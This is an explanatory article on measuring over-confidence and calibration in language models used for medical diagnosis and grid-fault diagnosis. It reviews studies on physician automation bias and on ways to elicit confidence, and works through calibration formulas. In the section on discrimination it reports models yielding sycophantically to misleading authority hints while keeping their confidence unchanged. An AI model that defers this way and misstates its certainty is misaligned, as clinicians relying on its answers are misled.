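# Measuring over-confidence in language models used for medical and energy diagnosis and forecasting

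## What a confident wrong answer is, and why accuracy does not show it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People now ask these programs medical and engineering questions, such as what diagnosis fits an X-ray and a short patient history, or what fault probably caused a list of substation alarms. Some of the answers are wrong. A model is over-confident when the confidence attached to its answers is higher than the share of them that are correct. The usual test score, the percentage of questions a model gets right, does not measure over-confidence.

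### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models diagnose the same 100 patients and each gets 80 right, so both have an accuracy of 80%. For each diagnosis, they also give a probability that it is correct. Model A gives 95% for all 100. Model B gives 95% for 67 diagnoses, all of them correct, and 40% for the other 33, of which 13 are correct and 20 wrong.

A clinician has no time to check all 100 diagnoses, so she checks only those with a confidence below 50%. With Model B she checks 33, which include all 20 errors. None of Model A's diagnoses fall below 50%, so she checks none of them and 20 patients keep a wrong diagnosis. If she checked 33 of Model A's diagnoses at random, she would find only six or seven of the errors on average.

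| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Confidence on the wrong diagnoses | 95% | 40% |
| Diagnoses the clinician checks | 0 | 33 |
| Errors among those she checks | 0 | 20 |
| Errors she never looks at | 20 | 0 |

The same applies to a grid operator. If the 100 cases are line faults and each answer names the failed component, an operator who trusts Model A's percentages sends 20 repair crews to the wrong equipment. With Model B, all 20 wrong answers are among those an engineer reviews before any crew leaves.

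The example simplifies real practice. If diagnoses given 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, about three of Model B's 67 confident diagnoses should be wrong, and the clinician would miss them. The example also assumes that she recognises an error once she looks at it, which evidence from trials with physicians makes doubtful.

Models rank differently in real tests when confidence counts toward the score. RadLE 2.0 is a radiology test of 200 cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports its results for 16 models. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4, could answer "I don't know", and lost points for confident errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first on the score that combines accuracy with confidence. The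 strongest models came close to a panel of radiologists on accuracy alone, but on the combined score the best model reached 758 of 2,000 points and the radiologists reached 988.7.

### The basic terms

**Confidence** is a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) meant as the probability that an answer is correct. The model may write the number itself, or a researcher may calculate it from the model's internal probabilities or from repeated runs.

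**Calibration** is the match between confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Model B gave 33 diagnoses a confidence of 40%, and 13 of them (39%) were correct, so it is well calibrated at that level. Model A's stated confidence is 95%, but it is right 80% of the time, and this 15-point gap is **over-confidence**.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong diagnosis at 95% confidence proves very little about it, because a well-calibrated model should get about five in every hundred such diagnoses wrong. A confident error is a wrong answer given at or above a confidence threshold fixed beforehand, say 90%. Even a well-calibrated model makes some confident errors, so they indicate over-confidence only when there are more of them than the model's stated percentages imply.

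**Discrimination** is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its level. A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. If it writes 80% next to every diagnosis and gets 80 of 100 right, its confidence does not help a clinician choose which diagnoses to check. A model can also discriminate perfectly while being badly over-confident about its errors. If it writes 99% next to its correct diagnoses and 90% next to its wrong ones, a clinician who learns to check everything below 95% will find every error. Someone who has the outcomes of past cases can rescale confidence that is merely too high, but rescaling cannot separate right and wrong answers that have the same confidence.

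*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports a result close to that worst case. The study tested models on dental and jaw cases with misleading hints in the prompt. When the hint was attributed to an authority, the models' average confidence did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy also fell more than confidence, so the gap between them widened.

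**Abstention** means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, and **coverage** is the share of cases a model does answer. If Model B abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, its coverage would be 67% and every answer it gave would be correct. Model A can't be made more accurate this way, because any confidence threshold keeps all 100 of its diagnoses or rejects all 100. Whether avoiding 20 errors justifies referring 13 cases that Model B would have diagnosed correctly depends on how serious an error is.

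Careful doctors ordinarily abstain when they know too little to help. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher who tests language models on medical cases, describes how he and his colleagues saw a model do otherwise. It gave a recommendation for a patient whose context was unfamiliar from its training, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. Lange says a thoughtful clinician would say "I need more information before I can say anything useful here."

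### Diagnosis and forecast

A diagnosis is about a present fact, such as whether a mass in the chest wall is a particular kind of tumour or whether an insulator has cracked. A pathologist or a line crew can, in principle, check it immediately. A forecast is about a future outcome, such as whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days or whether tomorrow evening's demand will exceed the available supply. Nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known.

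Low confidence means different things in diagnosis and forecasting. A diagnosis concerns a fact that somebody could find out, so 40% confidence is a good reason to order another test. Some of the doubt about a forecast will remain whatever anyone does. A model that made forecasts only when certain would never make one, and a 60% forecast may be the best that anybody could give.

A forecast that gives a 70% chance of a supply shortfall is not wrong just because no shortfall occurs, since three in ten such forecasts should end that way. Detecting over-confidence therefore requires a series of forecasts with known outcomes. Many energy forecasts are quantities, such as megawatts at 6 p.m., and their confidence is usually given as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. An over-confident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow.

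A diagnosis can be scored wrongly because someone has to decide what the true answer was. That decision is often another expert's opinion, and if the expert is wrong, a correct answer given confidently looks like a confident mistake.

### What people do with confident wrong advice

Confident wrong answers matter mainly because people pay attention to how sure a model sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, with an expression of certainty or doubt in every answer. Human raters, and classifiers trained on their ratings, then sorted the expressions into weak, moderate and strong. Of the answers that GPT-4o worded with strong certainty, 15% were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for the two smaller Llama models. GPT-4o's error rate was lowest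 in English (11%) and highest in Mandarin (18%).

In the second step, bilingual participants (45 each for French, German and Japanese) saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on replies with strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

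Rathi and colleagues then multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a person would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that are wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The bottom row is calculated from error rates on exam questions and reliance rates on trivia, not observed directly. The participants never saw a complete answer whose content might have made them suspicious. The reliance rates were measured directly, but they may be low for everyday use. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied even more on plain replies with no expression of certainty, which is how models mostly answer unless asked to hedge.

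Confident advice also makes people less likely to say they don't know. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could always answer "I don't know", and the AI advice was wrong more than half the time. Access to the advice nearly eliminated the "I don't know" answers. When accuracy was not rewarded, participants with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. They also reported higher confidence. Paying for accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it. This is a problem for anyone who plans to have a human check the model, because the check depends partly on that person's own doubt.

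Doctors are susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations against contrary evidence. Researchers described it in aviation long before language models existed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate in clinical work. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had made up. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

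Qazi and colleagues ran the corresponding trial with a language model, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the design. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and critiquing AI output, had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the reasoning.

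The physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top-choice diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, three of which were the same for both groups. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it was about 28 points there. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

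The trial by Qazi and colleagues had no group without AI, so it cannot show that flawed advice is worse than no advice. Another trial in Pakistan, described by Managed Healthcare Executive, found that unaltered advice helped substantially. Physicians with a language model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without one. Qazi and colleagues also did not vary how confident the recommendations sounded, so their trial shows that errors pass from model to physician, but not how much a more doubtful tone would have prevented this.

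An August 2026 study in *Radiology* comes closer to that question. A team at Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers interpret 100 chest cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, each reader went through the cases first unaided, then with one of two models assigned at random. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was 76% accurate, while GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was 27% accurate.

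AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no association and 2 means that the odds double. Readers used the model better when its confidence was higher (3.82) and when they had more expertise (2.06). High confidence tended to accompany correct decisions. The problem was the quality of the model's written reasoning. Better reasoning made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). In one case the model argued well for a synovial sarcoma when the patient had a different tumour, and four of five readers accepted it. Expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by nearly half (0.54). The study had only ten readers, and its cases came from a teaching collection, which probably makes them harder than the cases in a normal day's work.

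Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that explanations can help. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, some with no AI help and some with GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no help. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis (25% to 31%). Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, which is odd because a list of alternatives suggests doubt. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and a radiologist can reach the same wrong diagnosis without any help.

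Most of this evidence comes from staged cases, and the one result here from real consultations is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the patient, and did little better than chance. They took this as evidence that physicians were not directly copying its assessments. But the comparison pools all consultations, so it would miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a wrong assessment from the chatbot. We can only guess at the size of the effect for grid operators, because the participants in these experiments were all clinicians, patients or members of the public.

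Some evidence suggests that a warning attached to the individual case helps. In a follow-up trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating was the average from three other language models, not ChatGPT's own confidence. Physicians saw it together with the benchmark figure, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

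## Getting a confidence value out of a language model

Most evaluators want a confidence value from the model they are testing. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, look up the probability it assigned to its answer, repeat the question and count how often it gives the same answer, or judge how certain its reply sounds.

These methods can give different values for the same answer. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a study of medical consultation, describes a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model diagnosed appendicitis with a stated confidence of 60%. The token probability of that diagnosis was 76%, and the sampling agreement was 67% (10 of 15 runs). Finding out which method gives the best values requires many answers with known outcomes, not a single case.

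| Method | What the evaluator needs | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | 1, or 2 with a separate rating request |
| Token probability | The model's internal probabilities | 1 |
| Sampling agreement | The model's text and a rule for which answers count as the same | Often 8 to 20 |
| Wording of the answer | The model's text and a person or second model to score it | 1 |

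### Stated confidence

The evaluator asks for a confidence value in the prompt. In the simplest version, the model gives its answer and a number from 0 to 100 in one reply. In a two-step version, the model answers first, then the evaluator shows it the question and the answer in a second prompt and asks for a confidence rating. In a third version, the model divides 100% among all the options.

The third version prevents a common inconsistency. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) asked models about each of the four options of an exam question separately. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should total at most 100%, but on average they added up to between about 135% and 315%, depending on the method and the prompt.

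When a model states its confidence as "90", it generates that number the way it generates any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties the number to how often the model is right. Models also tend to use only a few high values. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one exam.

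### Token probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If a question has options A to D and the model answers B, the evaluator uses the probability of "B" at that position as the confidence value. This takes one run, but the provider has to release the probabilities (usually as logarithms, or log-probabilities). Otherwise the evaluator needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

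The value is the chance that the model writes B, given the prompt. It equals the chance that B is correct only if the model is well calibrated, and the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant usually makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models before and after that training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 5.7 to 10.9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 6.2 to 42.1 points for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

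Answers longer than one token need a rule for combining the probabilities. In the appendicitis case the model wrote three tokens, "append", "icit" and "is", with probabilities of 0.3204, 0.9722 and 0.9999. Their ordinary average is 0.76, the value given above. *EVADE* (2026), which describes a diagnosis system, uses the geometric mean instead:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of the token probabilities for "appendicitis" is 0.68, but their product, which is the probability of writing the whole word, is 0.31. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, because little else can follow "append" and "icit", and averaging hides much of it. Synonyms can instead make a model look less confident than it is. If it splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each term gets a lower probability than the diagnosis they both name.

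It is harder to get a confidence value from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer B in 60% of runs and to C in the other 40%. In a run that leads to B, the reasoning already supports B by the time the model writes its final letter, so the probability of "B" is close to 1. That probability doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the earlier steps. Kumaran gives essentially this explanation for a reversal in his results. Token probability separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence in models that answered directly, but stated confidence did better in four of seven tests with reasoning models.

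The relationship between answer probability and correctness can even reverse when a model reasons before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3, an open-weight model that can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter version, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off and less likely to be correct when it was on.

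Using the probabilities of the whole reasoning text is also difficult, because the text can run to thousands of tokens. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to store and process the full probabilities at that length. They tested more than ten other estimators on 347,496 reasoning texts from six open-weight models, including answers to clinical questions. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The best estimator, a separate model that read the reasoning text, reached only 0.672.

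Many providers also don't release the probabilities at all. One compromise is to ask for a stated confidence and then read the probabilities of its digits, which still needs access. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes "0." and the evaluator takes the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d:

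c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model assigns a probability of 60% to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 7, and these digits stand for confidences of 0.95 and 0.75, the overall confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. This weighted average gives finer values than the written digit alone.

### Sampling agreement

The evaluator runs the same question N times, groups answers that mean the same thing, and uses the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence value. The runs differ because the model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, nearly every run is the same, so the confidence value is close to 100% even when the answer is wrong.

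Agreement ignores how the remaining votes are spread. An entropy score takes that into account. If pᵢ is the share of votes for option i and K is the number of options,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

score = 1 − H / ln K

An option without votes adds nothing to H. The score is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when the votes are spread evenly.

Suppose a model reads the same list of substation alarms 20 times and each time chooses one of three causes. It names a transformer fault 17 times, a busbar fault twice and a failed relay once. Agreement is 17/20 = 0.85. The vote shares are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so their entropy is H = 0.138 + 0.230 + 0.150 = 0.518. Dividing H by ln 3 = 1.099 gives 0.472, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.53.

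| Votes in 20 runs | Agreement | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 2, 1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 17, 3, 0 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 7, 7, 6 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 20, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score of 0.53 does not mean a 53% chance of being right. It depends on K, the number of options, so adding a fourth option that got no votes would raise it to 0.63. An evaluator who wants a probability has to rescale the score against past outcomes. The agreement of 17 votes out of 20 is also only an estimate of the share that many more runs would give, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 95%.

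If the true cause were a failed relay, the answer "transformer fault" would be wrong, but its agreement would still be 0.85. If all 20 runs had named the transformer, both scores would be 1.00 and the answer would still be wrong, because neither formula uses the true cause. Repeated runs reveal uncertainty that changes the answer from run to run, but a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer every time.

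*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts a model's wrong default answer as a self-consistent error only if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as that answer. Althoubi reports that an entropy method in that study had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than guessing, but 0.88 on errors where the answers varied. He also cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where agreement among its answers exceeded 0.8. That figure is rough because it comes from students' coursework runs, which did not record the exact model version.

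Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match each other. Althoubi ran each problem eight times on two sizes of Qwen3 and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On the hard science questions, for example, it rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so majority voting did not get worse overall. But agreement between answers became less useful for finding the errors that remained.

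Runs may agree on a multiple-choice answer because of its position in the list rather than its content. In Ding's study, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled. Evaluators should therefore change the order between runs. With free-text answers, they also have to decide which answers count as the same. In the appendicitis case, three of the other five runs gave acute gastroenteritis and two gave viral gastroenteritis. Counting these as one diagnosis leaves the agreement at 67% but lowers H from 0.86 to 0.64.

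Sampling mostly wastes money when a model answers with one letter and no reasoning. At a temperature of 1, the share of runs that answer B approaches the token probability of B, which a single run gives exactly. Sampling is more informative for a reasoning model because each run can follow a different chain of steps. In the earlier example, repeated runs would recover the 60–40 split that the final token's probability doesn't show. Khanmohammadi and colleagues regard this as prohibitively expensive when every answer takes thousands of tokens. Testing 2,000 questions with 20 runs each requires 40,000 such answers.

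### The wording of the answer

A reply can sound sure or unsure without giving a number. Evaluators can measure this by having people or a second model score the text from 0 (very hesitant) to 1 (completely decisive). This method requires only one run of the model being tested and no special access to it. The score measures how certain the text sounds, so treating 0.8 as an 80% chance of being correct is an assumption.

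*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score how decisively seven models worded their reasoning steps. On short texts, Gemini's scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.88). The decisiveness of the models' wording was only weakly related to the difficulty of the problems. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, its accuracy fell to 6%, but its decisiveness was still 0.68.

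Training can also make a model sound less decisive without lowering its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues found that after Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reasoning texts, its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while a confidence measure based on token probabilities rose from 0.74 to 0.79. They scored reasoning steps, which users may never see, so their figures may not hold for the wording of final answers.

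### Three comparisons on medical questions

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested stated confidence in 12 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, so the 1,965 questions in the test were not all independent. The models gave their confidence by dividing 100% among the four answer options.

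Confidence averaged 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The largest gap in the paper's table is 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B, although the largest gap given in the text is 5.4, for GPT-4o. Four models, including GPT-3.5, were slightly more confident when they were wrong. Less accurate models tended to be more confident (correlation −0.40). Qwen2-7B, for instance, averaged 75.5% confidence with 46% accuracy. GPT-4o, however, was under-confident, averaging 63% confidence with 73.8% accuracy.

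In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. They left out Claude and Gemini because neither provided log-probabilities at the time. Each model gave an answer letter and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in one reply. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better.

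| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| AUROC, Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Best Brier score | 0.10 (GPT-4o) | 0.09 (GPT-4o) |
| Worst Brier score | 0.42 (Phi-3-Mini) | 0.35 (Gemma 2-9b) |

Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in all nine models. With the best threshold for each method, 72% of Llama 3.1-70b's wrong answers counted as confident by stated confidence, compared with 9.6% by token probability. Bentegeac and colleagues appear to have chosen these thresholds on the same questions they tested them on, which makes both methods look better than they would on new questions.

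GPT-4o's two Brier scores are almost equal even though its AUROCs are far apart. It got 89% of the questions right, and a fixed confidence of 89% on every question would give a Brier score of about 0.10. Token probabilities were also too high, with a median of 100% for GPT-4. An evaluator can use them to rank answers but would need to rescale them before reading them as probabilities of being correct.

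Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and GPT-4o on 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. It used the two-step method and reported expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

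| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

GPT-5's calibration error is half of GPT-4o's, so newer models look better calibrated, but some of that improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that stated 97% confidence in every answer and got 91% right would have an ECE of 0.06, even though its confidence wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Boie and colleagues report no AUROC in their main results, so we can't tell from their study whether stated confidence makes this distinction any better in newer models than in older ones.

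The average error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for skin questions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently over-confident. A model that is 60% confident and 70% accurate has an ECE of 0.10 but is under-confident, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to equate that ECE with at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten.

GPT-4o appears in all three studies, and its results differ a lot. It was under-confident by 11 points in the first study. Its median stated confidence in the second was at least 90%, about the same as its accuracy, and in the third it had the worst calibration of the six models. The questions differed, but the prompts probably mattered too, since dividing 100% among four options lowers the confidence given to the top one. An evaluator therefore measures a model together with a prompt, and should report both.

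### What stated confidence tracks

Two studies from June 2026 help explain why stated confidence is a weak guide to correctness. Kumaran had eight models, four of them reasoning models, answer general and expert exam questions and rate their confidence. Kumaran then showed the models their answers again and had them choose whether to commit, which meant showing the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain. The models were not told about this choice until after they had given their ratings.

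Kumaran calculated how well confidence predicted correctness and how well it predicted the later choice. Stated confidence predicted the choice better than correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token probability, there was no reliable difference.

This may simply be because a model abstains whenever its confidence is below some cut-off. Confidence would then predict abstention better than correctness, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. To test this explanation in the four non-reasoning models, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence explained by token probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49). This argument depends on token probability capturing most of the information about correctness in the model's confidence. That is plausible for models that answer directly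 but much less so for reasoning models, although the reasoning models' stated confidence showed the same pattern.

A model that can abstain will tend to give answers with high stated confidence and withhold the others. Its behaviour will therefore look consistent in testing, but that consistency is poor evidence that the confident answers are right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. They placed an answer to a question either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On a general-knowledge exam, the six open-weight models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in the same answers when these were presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to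 22 points.

The researchers inserted all four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, three of them wrong, so the model would not have chosen many of these answers itself. This may exaggerate the effect, which was smaller but still present on mathematics problems and on questions without options, at 8 to 20 points on average. A simple remedy is to paste the model's answer into a new user message and ask for the rating there. The second prompt that Boie and colleagues used is already close to this because it refers to "the proposed answer", which may partly explain why their calibration errors were fairly small.

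### Choosing a method

If a product shows users a model's stated confidence, or uses it to decide which cases go to a person, the evaluator has to test it, even if it is a weak measure. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, describes stated confidence as the most practical method for deployment, because it needs no access to the model's internals and people can read it directly. It is also the cheapest option for many commercial models. The best default seems to be a separate request that includes the answer in the user's message and asks the model to rate its confidence in that answer.

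Token probability is the better choice for multiple-choice questions when the model answers directly and the provider releases the probabilities. It beat stated confidence in every model that Bentegeac and colleagues tested, and it needs only one run. For reasoning models, sampling agreement makes more sense if the budget allows it, because it is the only one of the four methods that compares different chains of reasoning. None of the three medical comparisons tested it, so the argument for using it there is based mainly on how it works. Low agreement is a good reason to check an answer, but the check is still worth doing when agreement is high.

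Wording matters when users see only prose, as they usually do, because readers rely more on replies that sound certain. An evaluator can learn from the wording how certain an answer will seem to readers, but very little about whether it is right.

Evaluators can also combine methods. *EVADE* takes a weighted average of stated confidence and token probability, with the weight chosen on separate development cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes running a question several times and averaging the stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer. Recording values from two methods for each answer is worthwhile even without combining them, when the budget allows. Gani and colleagues found that estimates from token probabilities, internal activations and repeated sampling differed substantially for the same reasoning texts,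 so a conclusion that holds under only one of them may reflect the method more than the model.

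## Calculating calibration and discrimination

Once every answer has a confidence value and is marked right or wrong, calculating the measures takes a few lines of code. Choosing among them is harder, because a model can score well on one and badly on another. An invented set of 100 diagnoses shows how much their results can differ.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
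| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| 75% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 55% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All | 100 | 73 | 73% |

In the formulas below, N is the number of diagnoses, cᵢ is the confidence in diagnosis i, and yᵢ is 1 if that diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

### The reliability diagram and the signed gap

A reliability diagram has confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean over-confidence and points above it mean under-confidence.

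The table gives three points to plot. At 95% confidence, accuracy is 85%, which is 10 percentage points below the diagonal. At 75% confidence, accuracy is 50%, which is 25 percentage points below it. At 55% confidence, accuracy is 70%, which is 15 percentage points above it. As confidence increases, accuracy falls from 70% to 50% and then rises to 85%. If that dip is real, a clinician who checks the least confident diagnoses first starts with the 55% group, even though the 75% group has a higher error rate.

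A gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy may be due to chance when it is measured on only a few cases. For example, a model that is right 55% of the time would get at least seven out of ten diagnoses right about one time in four. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) points out that a reliability diagram does not show how many cases lie behind each point, so an evaluator should print the count next to each point.

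The signed gap is the average confidence minus the accuracy:

signed gap = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

The average confidence is (60 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.55)/100 = 0.85. The accuracy is 0.73, so the gap is 12 percentage points. A positive gap means that confidence is too high overall, but opposite errors cancel. If a model assigns 90% confidence to half its diagnoses and 50% to the other half, and 70% of each half are correct, the signed gap is zero even though every confidence value is off by 20 points.

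### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancelling because it uses the absolute gap in each confidence group, or bin. The weight of each gap is the share of answers in that bin, n_b/N:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the 100 diagnoses, this gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.15. On average, the confidence is 15 percentage points away from the share of correct answers.

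The two over-confident groups contribute 6 and 7.5 points. The ten diagnoses at 55% are under-confident and contribute 1.5 points, which the signed gap subtracts and ECE adds, so the signed gap is 12 points and ECE is 15. If all three groups were over-confident, the two measures would be equal. Guo and colleagues also define maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, for uses where the worst case matters most. Here it is 25 points.

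ECE ignores the direction of calibration errors, so researchers can mistake under-confidence for over-confidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on trivia questions with and without four answer options. On the easiest question set, the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90% to 95.6%, and its ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083. At least part of this 8.3-point error must be under-confidence, because at 95.6% accuracy, average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most 4.4 points. Chhikara's suggestion that the options inflated the model's confidence therefore can't fully explain the error.

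ECE also depends on the choice of bins, even for the same model and the same answers. With ten equal bins, the three groups in the table fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.15. With four equal bins, the bin from just above 50% to 75% contains both lower-confidence groups. Together they have an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 55%, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

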